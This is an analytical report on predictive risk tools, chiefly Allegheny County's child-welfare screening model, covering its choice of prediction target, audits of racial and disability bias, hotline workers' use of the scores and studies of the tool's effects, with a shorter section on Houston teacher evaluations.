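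### Scores and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Houston is again linking teachers' careers to test results. The Texas Education Agency took over the school district in June 2023, replaced the elected board and appointed Mike Miles as superintendent. In March 2025 the appointed board voted 8–0 for a new evaluation system for the district's roughly 11,000 teachers. Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay for performance* describes it as similar to the existing system, emphasizing classroom observations and growth in test scores. The district began using the new system in 2025–26 and planned to start basing many employees' salaries partly on the ratings in 2026–27.

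Value-added is one way to measure growth in test scores, and the 2017 settlement restricts only value-added scores that teachers cannot check. The new system also has a target distribution for its ratings, according to Houston ISD's *HISD's new pay for performance model explained*. This resembles the bell curve that McDonough criticised in New York, because a teacher's rating can depend on how many colleagues do better.

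The evidence on who leaves is limited. Miles said in September 2025 that the district was keeping a larger share of its highly rated teachers than of its lower-rated ones, including 89 percent of those in the top category, "Exemplary I". These figures came from 2024–25, under the previous evaluation system, according to Community Impact's *Houston ISD Superintendent Mike Miles touts retention rate among high performing teachers* (2025). Lower retention among poorly rated teachers could result from dismissals or resignations. Houston also lets teachers go for reasons other than their ratings. In May 2026 it was cutting an unknown number who lacked certification, according to Pearson's *Houston, Klein, and Hitchcock ISD assessing teacher contracts* (2026).

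Schools in Washington were still using IMPACT in November 2022, when DCist reported on a teacher the school system had fired in 2019 over a poor evaluation. The teacher accused the principal of fabricating it, and a hearing officer ordered the school system to reinstate him with back pay. The dispute was over a supervisor's rating and did not involve value-added scores, so giving more weight to human judgement does not by itself prevent wrongful dismissals.

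Houston's arrangements for evaluating teachers may soon change. Teacher turnover there was nearly double the Texas average in 2025–26, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Houston ISD board to consider Superintendent Mike Miles' resignation* (2026). Miles confirmed in December 2026 that he planned to resign. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, campaigned against state takeovers of schools and has promised to replace the state education commissioner on her first day in office, in January 2027. Miles expects the new commissioner to replace the board that adopted the evaluation system.

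## Audits of the outcomes that child-welfare models predict

To measure latent risk directly, the AFST's developers would have needed records of children whom the county left alone after a hotline call, as they explain in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of reports on the tool. But the county investigated 48 percent of the reports it was free to close between April 2010 and May 2016, and the investigations affected what happened to those children afterwards.

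The developers therefore looked for a recorded outcome that came close. Deaths and near-fatal injuries from maltreatment, the obvious choice, were too rare to train a model. In about five years, only 21 children suffered such harm more than 50 days after a report. Official findings of abuse or neglect had no very meaningful definition for general protective service referrals, the kind over which the county has discretion. The two remaining candidates were a new report about a child whose earlier report the county had closed, and the removal of a child whose report it had investigated.

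A re-referral records the decision of a caller, such as a teacher or neighbour, to contact the hotline, while a removal records an investigator's decision to request it and a judge's decision to order it. Re-referrals are far more common than removals. Of the children whose reports the county had closed, 53 percent were reported to the hotline again within two years.

### From two labels to one

The first version of the AFST had one model for removal and another for re-referral. It calculated both scores for every child in a report but showed the call screener only the highest score. In the county's example, an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, a younger child scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees a 15. That score means that someone is likely to report the older child again, but the screener can't tell it apart from a 15 for removal.

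The second version came into use in December 2018 and predicted only removal. In a 2024 summary of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said that the re-referral model "lacked face validity" because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. A custody dispute, for example, may lead to repeated calls. Black children are also more overrepresented in hotline calls than at any later stage, so a model that predicts calls tends to give them higher scores. Screeners often did not think that reports with high re-referral scores needed investigating.

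These are mostly judgements about what makes a good label, but the county also had some empirical evidence from hospital records of children's injuries. When the developers compared the scores with those records, the re-referral scores added no information beyond the removal scores.

The second version also changed the inputs, adding birth records and the allegation itself and dropping welfare records because the county's data on them had changed. The developers measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who went into foster care than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Guessing would give 50 percent. The first version achieved about 70 percent, after the developers corrected a higher figure that was inflated because siblings appeared in both the training and the test data. The second achieved 76 percent.

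### How investigations affect the label

To build the second version, the developers had 82,211 records, each covering one child in one report. The county had investigated 45,801 of them, and the developers trained the model only on those. For the other 44 percent, nobody knows whether an investigation would have ended in removal. But the tool scores new reports before anyone has decided whether to investigate.

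This is the selective labels problem, and it can bias the scores if screeners knew things the database does not contain. Suppose two reports look identical in the records, but one caller mentions that a capable grandmother has moved in. The screener closes that report and sends an investigator to the other family. The model is trained only on the outcome for the family without the grandmother, so it overestimates the risk for future families who have such a grandmother at home.

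An investigation also affects whether a child later enters foster care. The investigator may find problems that a judge would otherwise never have heard about, or may arrange help that makes removal unnecessary. In the county's records, 13 percent of children in investigated reports entered foster care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those in closed reports. These rates alone do not show how much of the difference comes from the investigations and how much from screeners choosing the more dangerous cases to investigate.

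The Allegheny County Department of Human Services disputes the charge that the AFST merely predicts the county's own decisions. It considers placement "reasonably independent" of its child-welfare system because a judge decides on each placement and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. Neither the courts nor the investigators see the score, so a high score cannot sway them directly.

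Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) report in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* that in Michigan a supervisor or judge rarely disagrees with an investigator who recommends placing a child in foster care. If Pennsylvania's judges also rarely refuse these requests, removal mostly reflects investigators' opinions. Hiding the model's score from investigators prevents them from deferring to it, but the score still influences which families they visit.

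That influence can create a feedback loop, in which the tool contributes to removals that later seem to confirm its predictions. The loop cannot have affected the second version's training data, because the developers stopped counting removals on 31 July 2016, just before the county began using the tool. It could affect any later version trained on newer records, and any test that compares scores with removals since August 2016.

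### Checking the scores against injuries

Because removal depends heavily on the authorities, the developers also compared the scores with an outcome the county does not control. They matched the county's records with those of the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most children in the county. About a quarter of the 64,371 children named in reports had visited the hospital's emergency department or been admitted.

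For the first version, the developers took the highest removal score each child had ever received. Of the children with a score of 20, 3.14 percent had gone to the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those with a score of 1. For self-inflicted injuries, which they counted only at ages 7 to 17, the figures were 0.65 and 0.03 percent. For accidental falls, they were 5.25 and 3.79 percent. A score that reflected only official scrutiny would not obviously be related so much more strongly to assaults and self-inflicted injuries than to accidental falls.

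The comparison has a flaw because a child's highest score could come after the injury. Hospital staff who treat an assaulted child may call the hotline, and the resulting report produces another score, which could be the child's highest. The developers also examined scores from the two years before each hospital visit, which avoids this problem. The average was 14.96 before an assault and 11.97 before an accidental fall, so the difference remained.

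In the second version, they compared children in the high-risk group (a score above 17, with a child aged 16 or under in the report) with all the others, counting only hospital visits after the report. They expressed the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the two groups had the same odds of a visit, and a ratio of 1.5 means the high-risk group's odds were 50% higher.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
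|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The developers included cancer as a check, since danger at home should not cause it. They found no strong link between cancer and the scores, and concluded that the AFST was identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. Their figures do not support so firm a conclusion. Among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was higher than the one for abusive injury, and its 95 percent confidence interval (1.16 to 2.43) excluded 1. In both racial groups, the scores were more closely related to injuries in general than to abusive injuries.

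Something besides abuse therefore probably contributes to these correlations. For instance, high-scoring families might live nearer the hospital or use it more. Cancer is rare in children, so the estimates for it are imprecise. Still, the hospital data give better support for the claim that high-scoring children are hurt more often than for the claim that the score singles out abuse.

The high-risk label also predicted injuries less well among Black children. It might be that removal overstates the danger they face, or that Black children outside the high-risk group are injured fairly often. The test that Obermeyer and colleagues applied to the health score would help here, by comparing the injury rates of Black and white children with the same AFST score. Those rates cannot be calculated from odds ratios. When the developers compared removal rates instead, they found that the scores were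 slightly too high for children who were not Black.

They also checked the second version against deaths and near-deaths that occurred more than 50 days after a report. Each extra point on the score was associated with about 0.07 more of these events per 1,000 children (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.11), or roughly 1.4 more per 1,000 at a score of 20 than at a score of 1. The events are too rare for the tool to predict them for a particular child.

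### The ACLU's audit

The people who built the tool did most of these checks. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) followed with an outside audit in 2023. The ACLU brought in HRDAG after the US Department of Justice became concerned about how the tool treated parents with disabilities, according to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*.

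According to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, the county gave the auditors anonymised records of reports from 2010 to 2014, three months of data from the tool in use in early 2021, and the weights that several versions of the tool gave each predictor. The auditors mainly studied an update of the second version. They recalculated the scores under different rules and retrained the model without certain groups of predictors.

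The auditors began with the cut-offs that the developers had chosen while building the model. The first version kept a predictor only if its statistical link with the outcome passed a threshold that the developers called "rather arbitrary" in a footnote. The auditors argue that such choices amount to policy, because a slightly different threshold could change whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis makes an investigation more likely.

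The 20-point scale can mislead too. Each point covers 5 percent of the children in the historical test data, so a score of 20 means only that a child's predicted risk is among the highest 5 percent. In the second version's test data, about 55 percent of the children who scored 20 went into foster care.

#### One score for a whole household

The model predicts removal for each child separately, but the screener sees a single result for the household, based on its highest-scoring child. The auditors give the example of three children with scores of 5, 10 and 18. Even if the call is about the child with a 5, the household counts as high risk.

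Larger families are more likely to reach the threshold under this rule. If 15 percent of children score 18 or more, a family with one child has a 15 percent chance of a high score. A family with three would have a 39 percent chance if the siblings' scores were unrelated. Siblings share many predictors, so the actual increase would be smaller.

When the auditors scored children individually, Black children and other children had fairly similar distributions of scores, except at the two ends of the scale. Under the county's household rule, 33 percent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The auditors classified a household as Black if the records listed anyone in the report as Black. Family size did not explain the difference, because Black households also had higher scores on average than other households of the same size.

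The county assessed every child because its staff had been required to do so before the tool existed and because they considered the choice of which child to record as the victim somewhat arbitrary. But the developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children. When the auditors tested it in ways closer to how screeners use it, they sometimes found lower accuracy and larger racial differences.

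#### Records that families cannot shed

Some predictors are based on whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, and a parent can do nothing to remove these markers. The jail marker applied to 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of others, and the probation marker applied to 27 percent of Black households and 9 percent of others.

These predictors added little accuracy. The model's AUC was 0.739 with every predictor and 0.737 without the "ever in" markers. This means that, out of 1,000 pairs of children in which only one went into foster care, the model ranked two fewer pairs correctly without the markers. Removing all the juvenile probation data had the same small effect on accuracy, but it reduced by more than 10 percent the share of families with a probation history who were rated high risk.

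However, the markers explain only a small part of the racial gap. Among reports that named at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Retraining the model without the markers narrowed the gap by about a tenth, from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

The auditors also found people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services. Scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had used them, enough to move a child from 15 to the high-risk threshold of 18. The county's records mostly omit families who pay for private treatment, so a parent with the same illness and better insurance might not raise the score.

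The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had addressed some of these concerns in 2019, when it said that scores change as a family's records change and that state law requires it to delete old maltreatment reports after a set time. The deletion requirement applies to hotline reports but not to the jail and probation markers. The county also said that it had left race out of the model because including it did not improve accuracy, but acknowledged that other predictors could reflect racial bias. HRDAG lists race among the tool's inputs, but the county's published list of variables for the second version does not include it.

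The audit provides less evidence on whether removal is a good stand-in for danger. The auditors had no separate measure of harm, and they declined to judge the tool's fairness or accuracy, partly because its "ground truth" is an action by the agency. Their accuracy figures also use removal as the outcome, so they show that the county could drop the markers and predict removal almost as well, but not whether it would become better or worse at finding children in danger.

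### Whether removal is a racially biased label

To test the developers' worry that removal is a better proxy among some racial groups than among others, researchers need to compare Black and white children who are in equal danger. Baron and colleagues attempt this using more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations in Michigan from 2008 to 2019.

They define a child's potential for future maltreatment by whether the agency would investigate the family again within six months if the child stayed at home. The records show this only for children who did stay, and nobody can know it for children in foster care. Comparing racial groups using only the children who stayed would be misleading if investigators had removed the most endangered children of one race more often than those of the other.

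Baron and colleagues get around this by using Michigan's nearly random assignment of cases. If a screener's calls almost never end in placement, nearly all the children in those calls stay at home, so the records show how many of their families the agency investigates again. Because the calls reached that screener more or less by chance, the same rate should apply to calls in general. The researchers estimate this rate separately for Black and white children by extending the trend among screeners with low placement rates to a placement rate of zero. They then do the same for investigators.

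Calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The difference was 1.1 percentage points, which implies rates of about 3.1 and 2 percent. Screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of the difference and investigators for the rest. Among investigated cases, Black children were 50 percent more likely to be placed in foster care, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The second comparison is closer to the AFST's label, since the tool is trained only on investigated reports.

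Almost all the disparity was among children with potential for future maltreatment. In that group, 8 percent of calls about Black children ended in placement, compared with 4 percent of calls about white children. Among the remaining children, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that the system may be failing white children by leaving too many in dangerous homes. They cite earlier Michigan research that found that children at risk of further maltreatment, both Black and white, did better in foster care.

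For a model that predicts placement, the label's error depends on race, because the label captures danger to Black children twice as often as danger to white children. Suppose that in each group, 1.5 percent of the children who would not be maltreated go into foster care. A Black child with a 20 percent chance of future maltreatment then has a 2.8 percent chance of placement, and a white child with a 40 percent chance of future maltreatment has a 2.5 percent chance. If a model could infer race from its other inputs and predicted placement perfectly, it would rank the white child lower, even though that child's risk of maltreatment is twice as high.

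#### Evidence from other states

A companion study by four of the same researchers, *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), uses records from most of the country. The researchers can't observe how children placed in foster care would have fared at home, but only 6.2 percent of investigated children are placed. Suppose that 6 of 100 children are placed and that the agency investigates 15 of the other 94 again. The overall rate of further maltreatment is about 16 percent if the 6 would have fared like the rest, and 21 percent if all 6 would have been maltreated again. The true figure probably lies between the two, which is a narrow enough range to estimate the racial disparity in placement.

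They again found that Black children were more likely to be placed in foster care than white children with the same potential for maltreatment. The gap was more than five times as large among children with that potential as among those without it. It shrank between 2008 and 2020, mainly because fewer Black children with potential for maltreatment were placed. The national figures exclude Pennsylvania, whose data begin only in 2014, so neither study directly estimates the bias in the AFST's label.

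Errors in recording race may hide part of the disparity. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, by Baron, Doyle and colleagues, compared investigators' records with how children described their own race and found that investigators misclassified 8 to 9 percent of Black and white children. These errors concealed about 24 percent of the disparity in placements.

#### The case for differences in underlying risk

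Other researchers think Black children enter the system more often mainly because they face more danger. Child Welfare Monitor's *What is the cause of racial disparity in child welfare?* (2023) describes a paper by Brett Drake and 12 colleagues, including the AFST developer Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that callers reported Black children at similar or slightly lower rates than white children, after adjustment for income and family circumstances. Among investigated children, Black children were no more likely than white children to enter foster care.

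The Star Tribune opinion article *New Minnesota law gambles on child safety* cites a 2013 study of national data in which racial differences in placement disappeared after adjustment for case characteristics. AEI's *Reducing Racial Disparities in Foster Care Might Endanger Black Children* quotes a recent paper that compared reports with evidence of harm that came from outside the child-welfare system and found no sign that callers over-report Black children.

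Much of this disagreement is about what to adjust for. If officials watch poor families more closely, and Black families are more often poor, adjusting for income removes a racial gap that the extra scrutiny created. The adjustment may be appropriate for testing whether individual officials treat Black and white families differently, but it may hide a problem with the label a model is trained to predict. If the same danger is more likely to be recorded when a family is poor, the label will distort the model's rankings whatever the officials' motives.

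The evidence on reporting is a more serious challenge, because Baron and colleagues measure danger by new investigations, which usually begin with a call. They point out that if callers are quicker to report Black families, the studies understate the disparity, since a Black child with the same record would be in less danger. But if callers report Black children less often than the harm warrants, the studies overstate the disparity, and some of the 55 percent reflects real danger. In the national study, the researchers also use stricter measures, such as a later official finding of maltreatment, but these still come from the child-welfare agencies.

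Deaths and injuries treated in hospital would be better outcomes to compare, although they are also incomplete because most neglect never puts a child in hospital. Until someone compares them for children with equal scores in Allegheny County, racial bias in the AFST's label remains a reasonable suspicion, supported by fairly strong evidence from other states.

### Targets used elsewhere

By 2021, child-welfare agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools, according to the ACLU. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the places with similar systems. Older checklists are still more common. About two-thirds of states use a version of Structured Decision Making, in which a caseworker answers a short set of questions about the family and adds up the points.

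The version of the checklist that California introduced in 2007 aims to predict recurrent maltreatment, which complicates comparisons with the AFST. The AFST's developers compared the 7 percent of families that each system rated riskiest. In Allegheny County, 36 percent of these families later had a child placed, compared with 13 percent in California. The developers took this as an encouraging sign for their model, but they had trained it to predict placement, which was not the checklist's main purpose. The families also lived in different states, and those in Allegheny County had two years in which a placement could occur, while those in California had 18 months.

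A later comparison avoids some of these problems because it applied both methods in California. Researchers at the University of Southern California built a prototype closely modelled on the AFST and again looked at the riskiest 7 percent. Of the children the prototype selected, 74.9 percent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of those the checklist selected. The prototype's group also had higher rates of official abuse findings (33.0 against 12.8 percent) and of three further reports (29.5 against 12.7 percent). The prototype therefore did better on outcomes other than removal too, although all three outcomes come from the child-protection system's own records.

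Allegheny County was using a third version of the AFST by 2023, and its Department of Human Services still described the tool as part of its hotline's work in late 2026. The county has changed how it uses the scores more than what they predict. Under the rules it published in 2024, the software recommends investigating a household with a score of 18 or more and a child under 16, and closing the report if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. Originally, it recommended closing a report only if the score was 10 or lower and every child was at least 12. Supervisors can overrule either recommendation. The tool still predicts whether a child will be removed from home.

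## What hotline workers, families and reporters found

County records show a family's score and whether the hotline sent an investigator, but not what the worker thought of the score. To find out, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the Allegheny County hotline twice in July 2021 for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, whom they asked to think aloud as they worked. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the AFST, and two supervisors make another 14 decisions with a score in front of them. By then the county was using the tool's second version, which predicted only removal.

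### Safety now and removal within two years

Workers judged whether a child was safe at the time of the call. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether the parents had problems with drugs or alcohol. The score predicted the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. One screener told the researchers that this risk was "not feeling like it's super relevant to the decision".

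The developers chose the long horizon because they expected workers to notice immediate danger themselves and wanted the score to add a longer view. In 2018 a deputy director of the county's Department of Human Services attributed the screeners' reluctance to a lack of trust in the score. Kawakami and colleagues found that the disagreement went beyond trust. Some workers rejected basing decisions on long-term risk at all, while others accepted it in principle but did not know how to combine a two-year forecast with a judgement about today.

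The two sides therefore disagree about the target of interest, and would do so even if removal were a perfect record of serious harm. The workers aren't obviously right, because a screener who considers only the latest allegation could miss the kind of long history that led the county to build the tool.

Four screeners and one supervisor also objected to removal as a label, considering it a poor stand-in for abuse or neglect, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews with the same 13 people. One screener said that most placements followed family conflicts, such as a teenager refusing to go home, though the researchers did not check this. Another described the intervention effect, saying that the county's involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal "because we're the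 only ones that can remove the children".

### How workers discounted and worked around scores

Workers mostly overrode a score when they knew something about the family that the model did not account for. In one case, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child already in custody. The family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the report because investigating the home would not help a child who was not living there. In another, a father's records seemed to have raised the score, although he was in jail and had no contact with the child.

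Workers also overrode low scores. When a caller alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine, the software recommended closing the report. The screener thought the allegation was serious and planned to send it on for investigation.

The county had told workers little about how the model worked because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers experimented anyway, guessing scores in advance, discussing surprising ones across their desks, and running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. When entering allegations, one worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if that might unfairly raise the score.

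Hotline workers were wrong about some parts of the model. Many thought each additional person on a report raised the score, but the model gave the number of children a negative weight. Some thought the type of allegation made little difference, although the county had added it to the model in 2018. Their accounts are better evidence of how they used the scores than of how the model calculated them.

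Workers also felt pressure to go along with high scores. A supervisor who overrode a mandatory investigation had to write a justification, and an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Some workers said they occasionally followed a high score against their own judgement. One screener said the tool had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers watched the same person switch from closing a report to investigating it because of a high score, even though the score was below the level that made an investigation mandatory.

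Some workers found the tool helpful. All four supervisors and four of the screeners used it when they were unsure or in a hurry. One screener valued it as a check on personal prejudice, for example about a dirty house. But workers generally ignored scores from 10 to 14.

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, whose tool comes from the same designers, treated middling scores in the same way. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which do not depend on what people remember or choose to tell a visitor. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, but Eiermann and colleagues found no resistance to algorithms on principle. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said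 the algorithm relied too much on past records and particular risk factors and lacked context. These complaints concern the model's inputs, so a better prediction target would not by itself have answered them.

### What the score alone would have decided

Cheng and colleagues also compared the hotline's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with those the county would have made by following the score alone. Under their hypothetical rule, the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and close the other reports. They left out reports that the law or an open case required the county to investigate.

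In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that the county's own analysis used different data and exclusions, and sent them an updated dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations on 35,697 records from after the tool's launch, each covering one child in one report. The table gives the share of children whose reports led, or would have led, to an investigation.

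| Data and decision-maker | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: workers before the AFST | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Original data: workers with the AFST | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Original data: score alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Updated data: workers before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Updated data: workers with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
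| Updated data: score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In both datasets, the racial gap in the workers' decisions was less than half of what the score alone would have produced. The papers describe this as workers reducing the disparity, but the reduction is relative to deciding by score alone, which the county never did. In the updated data, the actual gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool.

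Workers narrowed the gap by overriding the score in both directions, not simply by going easier on Black families. In the original data, 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children had reports that workers closed but the score alone would have sent for investigation. The published totals imply that about 13 percent of Black children and 19 percent of white children had reports that workers investigated but the score alone would have passed over. Several workers said they did not consider race, but five screeners said they did, to allow for racial bias in what callers reported.

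The size of the gap depends partly on the cut-off used. Cheng and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers opened. That was roughly true in the original data, but in the updated data, relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of about 59 percent of Black and white children, compared with 47 percent under the workers' decisions. The higher number of investigations does not fully explain the gap, because Black children would have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated under the score, compared with 1.16 times under the workers' decisions. In the original data, the score also produced a larger gap than the workers' decisions at every other cut-off the researchers tried.

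Until December 2017, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some reports, but the researchers used corrected scores. Some workers who seem to have overruled the tool may actually have followed the score on their screen.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from using removal as a label, because the first version's scores could also reflect the chance of a new report. The gap is not necessarily an error, since a larger share of the Black children may have been in danger.

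Cheng and colleagues tried to measure errors as well. They counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. In the updated data, the score was right for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent, and the researchers withdrew their conclusion that the score was more accurate. They had already doubted the value of the comparison because it was based on outcomes that the workers were not trying to predict.

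The AFST's developers object to Cheng and colleagues' comparison. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan call it "purely theoretical" because nobody designed the tool to run without people. Their evaluation compares decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Cheng and colleagues knew that the county did not let the tool decide alone, but they ran the comparison because critics feared that a county short of money might one day do so.

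The objection is correct about the tool's effects, because a hypothetical policy cannot show whether giving workers the score widened or narrowed the gap. But the comparison does describe the recommendations workers received, some of which required an investigation unless a supervisor intervened. In the updated data, 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children had scores in this mandatory category. In the original data, supervisors closed the reports of only 21 percent of the children in it.

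### What affected families said

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families involved with child-welfare agencies, agency employees and service providers. The researchers included developers of the AFST. Participants' low comfort with algorithms came largely from distrust of the existing system, and the researchers suggested greater transparency and better communication as remedies.

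For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom an agency had investigated and people who worked in child welfare. The researchers worked without an agency partner and raised the question of whether predictive tools should exist at all. Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Only one trusted child-welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and 26 did not.

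Several participants questioned what the models measure. The director of a private child-welfare agency said that six past cases on a family's file meant the system had failed to help six times. "It's measuring the system," the director said. A lawyer said that the models could just as easily be measuring the extent of racism or surveillance. Some participants wanted to use the data instead to evaluate agencies, caseworkers and the people who make reports.

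Most of the objections were broader. Parents and caseworkers said the agency punished families for being poor instead of helping them, and they expected a predictive tool to lead it to monitor more families. Even a model trained on a perfect record of harm would not remove that concern if it led to more investigations. Some would have accepted using predictions to direct money or childcare to families, but others feared that help from the agency would bring surveillance.

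Neither study estimates how common these views are. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and an organisation for affected parents. Most participants lived in New York or California, where they would not have encountered the AFST. Few were former foster children, who might worry more about cases in which an agency did nothing.

### Press investigations and official complaints

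Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, brought the AFST to wider attention in the 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. Cheng and colleagues list Eubanks among the critics who argue that such tools learn from biased records and do not predict actual abuse or neglect, which is an objection to the prediction target. Critics also objected to bias against poor families and to the prospect of full automation.

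The county replied that workers still made the decisions, and that not using the tool "might be unethical because of its accuracy". It meant accuracy in predicting removals and new reports, which does not answer the objection that these are the wrong things to predict. On poverty, the county said that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. One supervisor pointed out to Cheng and colleagues that other records common among poor families, such as records of public mental health care, could still raise their scores.

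In April 2022 the Associated Press published an investigation that raised questions about whether the AFST and similar tools elsewhere were reliable and whether they would entrench racial disparities. The story, which drew on research by Cheng and colleagues and was also carried by Medical Xpress (2022), reported that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. County officials called the tool an aid to social workers, who could override it, according to a summary by the NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies. A poor label could cause both unreliable scores and racial disparities, but so could poor inputs or the way the county combined children's scores.

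The following January, the Associated Press's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the AFST in autumn 2022. They said they were concerned about discrimination against people with disabilities, including parents with mental health problems. This is mainly an objection to the model's inputs, such as the behavioural health records that the ACLU later examined.

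Two people told the Associated Press that lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had cited the AP's investigation when urging them to file formal complaints, so the complaints were not entirely independent of the press coverage. It is unclear whether the department ever reached a conclusion.

### Tools withdrawn elsewhere

Illinois and Los Angeles County both dropped tools from private companies after brief trials. Cheng and colleagues cite high error rates and secrecy about how the tools worked as the reasons, and do not mention the choice of outcome to predict. Los Angeles later turned to the AFST's developers for a new model.

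Oregon's hotline workers stopped using a screening algorithm at the end of June 2022, two months after the Associated Press investigation. The state's Department of Human Services said it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. A label that reflects unequal treatment could produce such disparities, but the department did not cite the label as its reason for dropping the algorithm.

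### The limits of testimony

The interviews support the claim by Guerdan and colleagues that models of this kind have worried social workers. They also show that many workers were trying to answer a different question from the one the model was built to answer, a mismatch that no county database records. An analyst who saw only the overrides might have concluded that the workers distrusted computers.

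Interviews cannot show how often that mismatch led to a worse decision, or what happened to the children. The workers had little way of knowing either. Before the AFST, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners never learned what happened to a family after they made their recommendation. A screener who closes a report with a score of 20 may have spared a family a needless investigation or left a child in danger, and finding out which requires following the child afterwards.

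## Trials and before-and-after studies of acting on the scores

A model trained on the wrong outcome can still improve on the practice it replaces. Before the AFST, Allegheny County's screeners had little time to read a family's records, so even a biased summary might have helped. A score can also rank people perfectly and fail to help them, because nobody acts on it or because the action doesn't work.

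To measure the effect of using a score, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The most reliable way is to choose at random the cases in which decision-makers see the score. Otherwise, researchers compare decisions before and after decision-makers start using the score, or compare people just above and just below a cut-off.

### Racial gaps before and after the AFST

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 93,650 reports that Allegheny County received between January 2010 and September 2019. Screeners could choose whether to investigate 79,725 of them, and the law required the county to investigate the rest. The researchers classified a report as Black if it listed any Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black child.

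Before the tool was introduced, the investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. The gap then fell by 3.3 points, as the rate dropped by about 4 points for Black children and by less than 1 point for white children. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap fell by 3.1 points, from 6.4.

The change was largest among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where a gap of about 9 points shrank by 6.0 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the rule that sends most of these reports for investigation by default. The reduction lasted among high-scoring reports, but across all reports the gap fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced and later widened again.

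How much the gap narrowed depends on the data. It narrowed by only 0.7 points in the updated figures from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, which count children instead of reports and end in May 2018.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the tool's arrival did not coincide with other changes in how the county handled reports. But in 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services listed several. It had required a preliminary home visit for households with a child under 7, and it lowered that age to 4 when it introduced the tool. It also began asking screeners, who had mainly gathered information for their supervisors, to recommend a decision.

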